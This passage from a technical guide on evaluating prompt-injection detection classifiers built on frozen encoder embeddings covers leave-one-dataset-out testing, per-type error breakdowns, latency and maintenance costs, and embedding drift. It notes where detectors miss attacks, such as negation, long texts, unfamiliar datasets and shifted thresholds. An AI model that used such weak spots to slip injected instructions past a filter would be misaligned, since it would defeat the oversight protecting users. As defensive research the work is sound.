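These figures are rough. The first test set has only 40 harmless prompts, so a 1% limit on false alarms allows none. Akinrele and Gowda also set the 1% thresholds using the test sets themselves, which a developer can't do in practice. DeBERTa's detection rate on the look-alikes had a standard deviation of 19 points across the splits, which is a good reason to retrain each candidate several times before comparing them.

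The advantage of word counts on the look-alikes may not carry over to real traffic either. The attacks and the harmless prompts in that set come from different collections, so a word-based classifier can rely on any consistent difference in wording between the collections. Akinrele and Gowda attribute its success to such differences.

Word counts and BGE embeddings each do well where the other does badly, but a poor method of combining them can lose that benefit. Akinrele and Gowda also tried a learned combination that used word-based and rule-based scores when the embedding classifier was unsure. On the look-alikes it scored 0.66, compared with 0.81 for word counts alone, and it caught no attacks at 1% false positives. This is probably because a cascade doesn't use the other scores to correct the first classifier when that classifier is confident but wrong.

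### Leaving out whole datasets

Most developers build a test set by collecting several public datasets and setting aside a random part of each. Fomin shows that this overstates how well a classifier handles prompts from new datasets. He collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, merged two that were nearly the same, and trained linear classifiers on the internal vectors of language models. In ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset supplies both training and test prompts, the classifier built on Llama 3.1 had an AUC of 0.996. He then trained it on 16 of the 17 datasets and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this until each dataset had been left out once. The AUC over all these predictions was 0.912.

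In terms of errors, the chance of ranking a harmless prompt above a malicious one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%, a factor of 22. With three other language models the AUC fell by between 8.0 and 16.5 points. Six of the datasets come with official test splits, which allows a comparison one dataset at a time:

| Dataset | Accuracy, other prompts from it in training | Accuracy, whole dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
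| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| Safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The two columns use different samples of each dataset, so the gaps are approximate.

The gap probably arises partly because a classifier can learn to recognise the dataset instead of the attack. Eleven of the 17 datasets are either entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so knowing that a prompt came from one of them is enough to label it. A linear classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the same internal vectors with 89% accuracy. Fomin doesn't claim to have proved that such shortcuts cause the gap, and seven standard methods for reducing them failed to close it.

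If two heads have both learned that a certain email format means "harmless", each will look accurate on a random split, and their few misses won't show what happens to an attack in that format. So the developer should fill in the error table with predictions on left-out datasets. This takes little compute with frozen encoders, because each text needs embedding only once per encoder. For 17 datasets and two encoders, the developer trains 34 small heads, and in Fomin's experiments each logistic regression took minutes. Fine-tuning one encoder would require 17 full training runs.

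Testing on left-out datasets can also show that encoders fail in different places. The classifier on Llama 3.1 caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in the output of software tools, and the one on the smallest Qwen model caught none. Fomin measured both at a fixed threshold of 0.5, so this difference isn't necessarily strong evidence for combining them. If the Qwen classifier had scored all these prompts 0.45, a lower threshold would have caught every one.

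Thresholds are unreliable on new sources of harmless text too. At a threshold of 0.5, the Llama classifier flagged 0.4% of the prompts in Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions, and 17.4% of the Enron emails. A pair may match the single classifier's false-positive rate on instructions but have a much higher rate on emails, so the developer should check that the rates match on every kind of harmless text the filter will process.

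Leaving out one dataset understates the drop in performance in real use when the datasets were collected in similar ways, because they share patterns. Fomin also warns that the method measures how well a classifier handles different texts, not texts designed to get past it. A developer who compares ten encoders on the same left-out datasets and keeps the best will overestimate how well it performs, so at least one dataset should stay unused until the choice is final.

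### One table for each type of text

Overall figures can hide the cases that a second encoder was supposed to fix. The developer should label each test text by type and repeat the error table for every type. Here is an invented breakdown of the 100 misses from the first table:

| Type of harmful text | Texts | First misses | Second catches of those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 700 | 40 | 30 |
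| Typos and disguised spellings | 100 | 25 | 20 |
| Other languages | 100 | 20 | 12 |
| Meaning depends on a negation | 50 | 8 | 1 |
| Longer than 512 tokens | 50 | 7 | 0 |

This second encoder helps with typos but does almost nothing for negation or long texts. Splitting the long texts and training on more negated examples would probably help more with those.

Rows with few misses give imprecise estimates. Catching 0 of 7 misses is still consistent with a true catch rate of about 35%. To estimate that rate as precisely as the overall one, the developer would need about 100 misses, which at a miss rate of 14% means collecting about 700 long harmful texts. Writing or gathering extra texts of the two or three types that matter most is usually more practical than enlarging the whole test set.

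Harmless texts need the same breakdown, particularly those that resemble attacks. Akinrele and Gowda split their results by prompt length and vocabulary complexity, and no method was best in every group. On short prompts with little context, the leading detector caught 29% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. In the group whose harmless prompts were full of suspicious words, the method with the best F1 caught no attacks at that rate.

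Pooling the types raises ρ because they differ in difficulty, and separate tables also avoid this. The pooled ρ is still correct for traffic with the same mixture of types, but it will be wrong once the mixture changes.

### Running costs

By Ahmed and colleagues' timings, one encoder and its head take about 37 milliseconds per message. Two such classifiers take about 74 milliseconds if they run one after the other. Running them at the same time on separate processors takes about 37 milliseconds, but still doubles the computing bill. Delays also become more common, because the result has to wait for the slower classifier. If each classifier is slow on 1% of messages, independently, the pair is slow on about 2%.

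Two services can also fail separately. The developer has to decide in advance whether, if one is down, the filter blocks messages, passes them or relies on the remaining encoder. If it relies on the remaining encoder, that encoder's classifier needs a separate threshold, because its usual one was chosen for use with the other classifier.

Adding an encoder also adds maintenance, which is easy to overlook. Each encoder has its own licence, software and release schedule, and a new version can change the embedding of every text. The developer then has to retrain only the updated encoder's head and check the combined threshold if the classifier uses decision-level fusion, but has to retrain the whole head if it uses a joined embedding. In both cases, the developer has to keep the labelled texts and embed them again.

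### How much can an encoder change before its head fails?

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) report in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* that tiny changes to embeddings can break a classifier trained on them. They trained logistic regression heads to recognise toxic comments from the embeddings of two Qwen models, then altered the test embeddings without retraining the heads. According to their summary, a change of σ = 0.02, which they describe as a drift of about one degree, lowered the AUC from 85% to 50%, no better than chance. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the wrong classifications had a confidence above 0.8.

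The one degree is wrong for the main version of the experiment. Sahoo and colleagues scale each embedding to length 1 and then add independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every one of its 896 or 1,024 numbers. For 896 numbers, the typical length of the noise is

0.02 × √896 = 0.60

Random noise in so many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the embedding, so the angle between a text's old and new embeddings is about arctan 0.60, or 31 degrees. With 1,024 dimensions, it is 33 degrees. A drift of one degree would need a σ of about 0.0006. At 31 degrees, the cosine between the old and new embeddings is 0.86, close to the average of 0.83 between different vocabulary entries in e5-small, an encoder whose embeddings are crowded together.

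Even this much noise may not explain a fall to chance. By the paper's estimate, a typical total is 1 away from the threshold, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.6. That would reverse only about 5% of verdicts.

The stated angle does fit another version of the experiment, in which every embedding moves by 0.02 in the same direction. Apart from a small effect of rescaling, this shift adds the same amount to every text's total, so it should leave the ranking and the AUC almost unchanged. But Sahoo and colleagues report an AUC close to 50% for every kind of drift at its largest size, which suggests a mistake in the experiment, for instance in how the program prepared the altered embeddings for the head.

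All the drift was simulated, and Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may behave differently and that nobody has established how large they are. Results from real updates are more mixed. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained linear classifiers on the internal vectors of four language models and applied them, unchanged, to two later models derived from each. On a set of prompts in which the safe ones contain alarming words, the transferred classifiers still beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUC. But in a second set they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful, so they weren't good filters even though they still worked after the update.

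At the other extreme, switching to an encoder with a different base model usually makes the old head useless. For changes between these extremes, the developer has to test whether the old head still works. *Cross-Version Compatibility of TESSERA Embeddings Through Lightweight Translation* (2026), a study of satellite data, fitted small converters from one version's embeddings to another's and kept the classifier fixed. It found that measuring the similarity between converted and real embeddings was no substitute for measuring the classifier's accuracy.

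Such converters can avoid the need for retraining. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025) describes a linear map from new embeddings back to the previous version's space, which caused no loss in live tests. For search, *When the Bill Falls* (2026) cites a converter that takes less than 10 microseconds per query and keeps 95% to 99% of the results that full re-embedding would find. Another option is to make the head depend less on the exact coordinates. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tested classifiers that describe each text by its relation to a fixed set of reference texts. Those trained on a shared set held up better than ordinary classifiers when the underlying language model was fine-tuned.

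A text filter rarely needs a converter if the developer still has the labelled data, because a logistic regression head takes only minutes to retrain. It is harder to notice that a hosted encoder has changed. To detect this, the developer can store the embeddings of a few hundred fixed texts and request them again every day. Any change beyond rounding error is a reason to rerun the error tables, since the new version may have blind spots that the other encoder does not cover.
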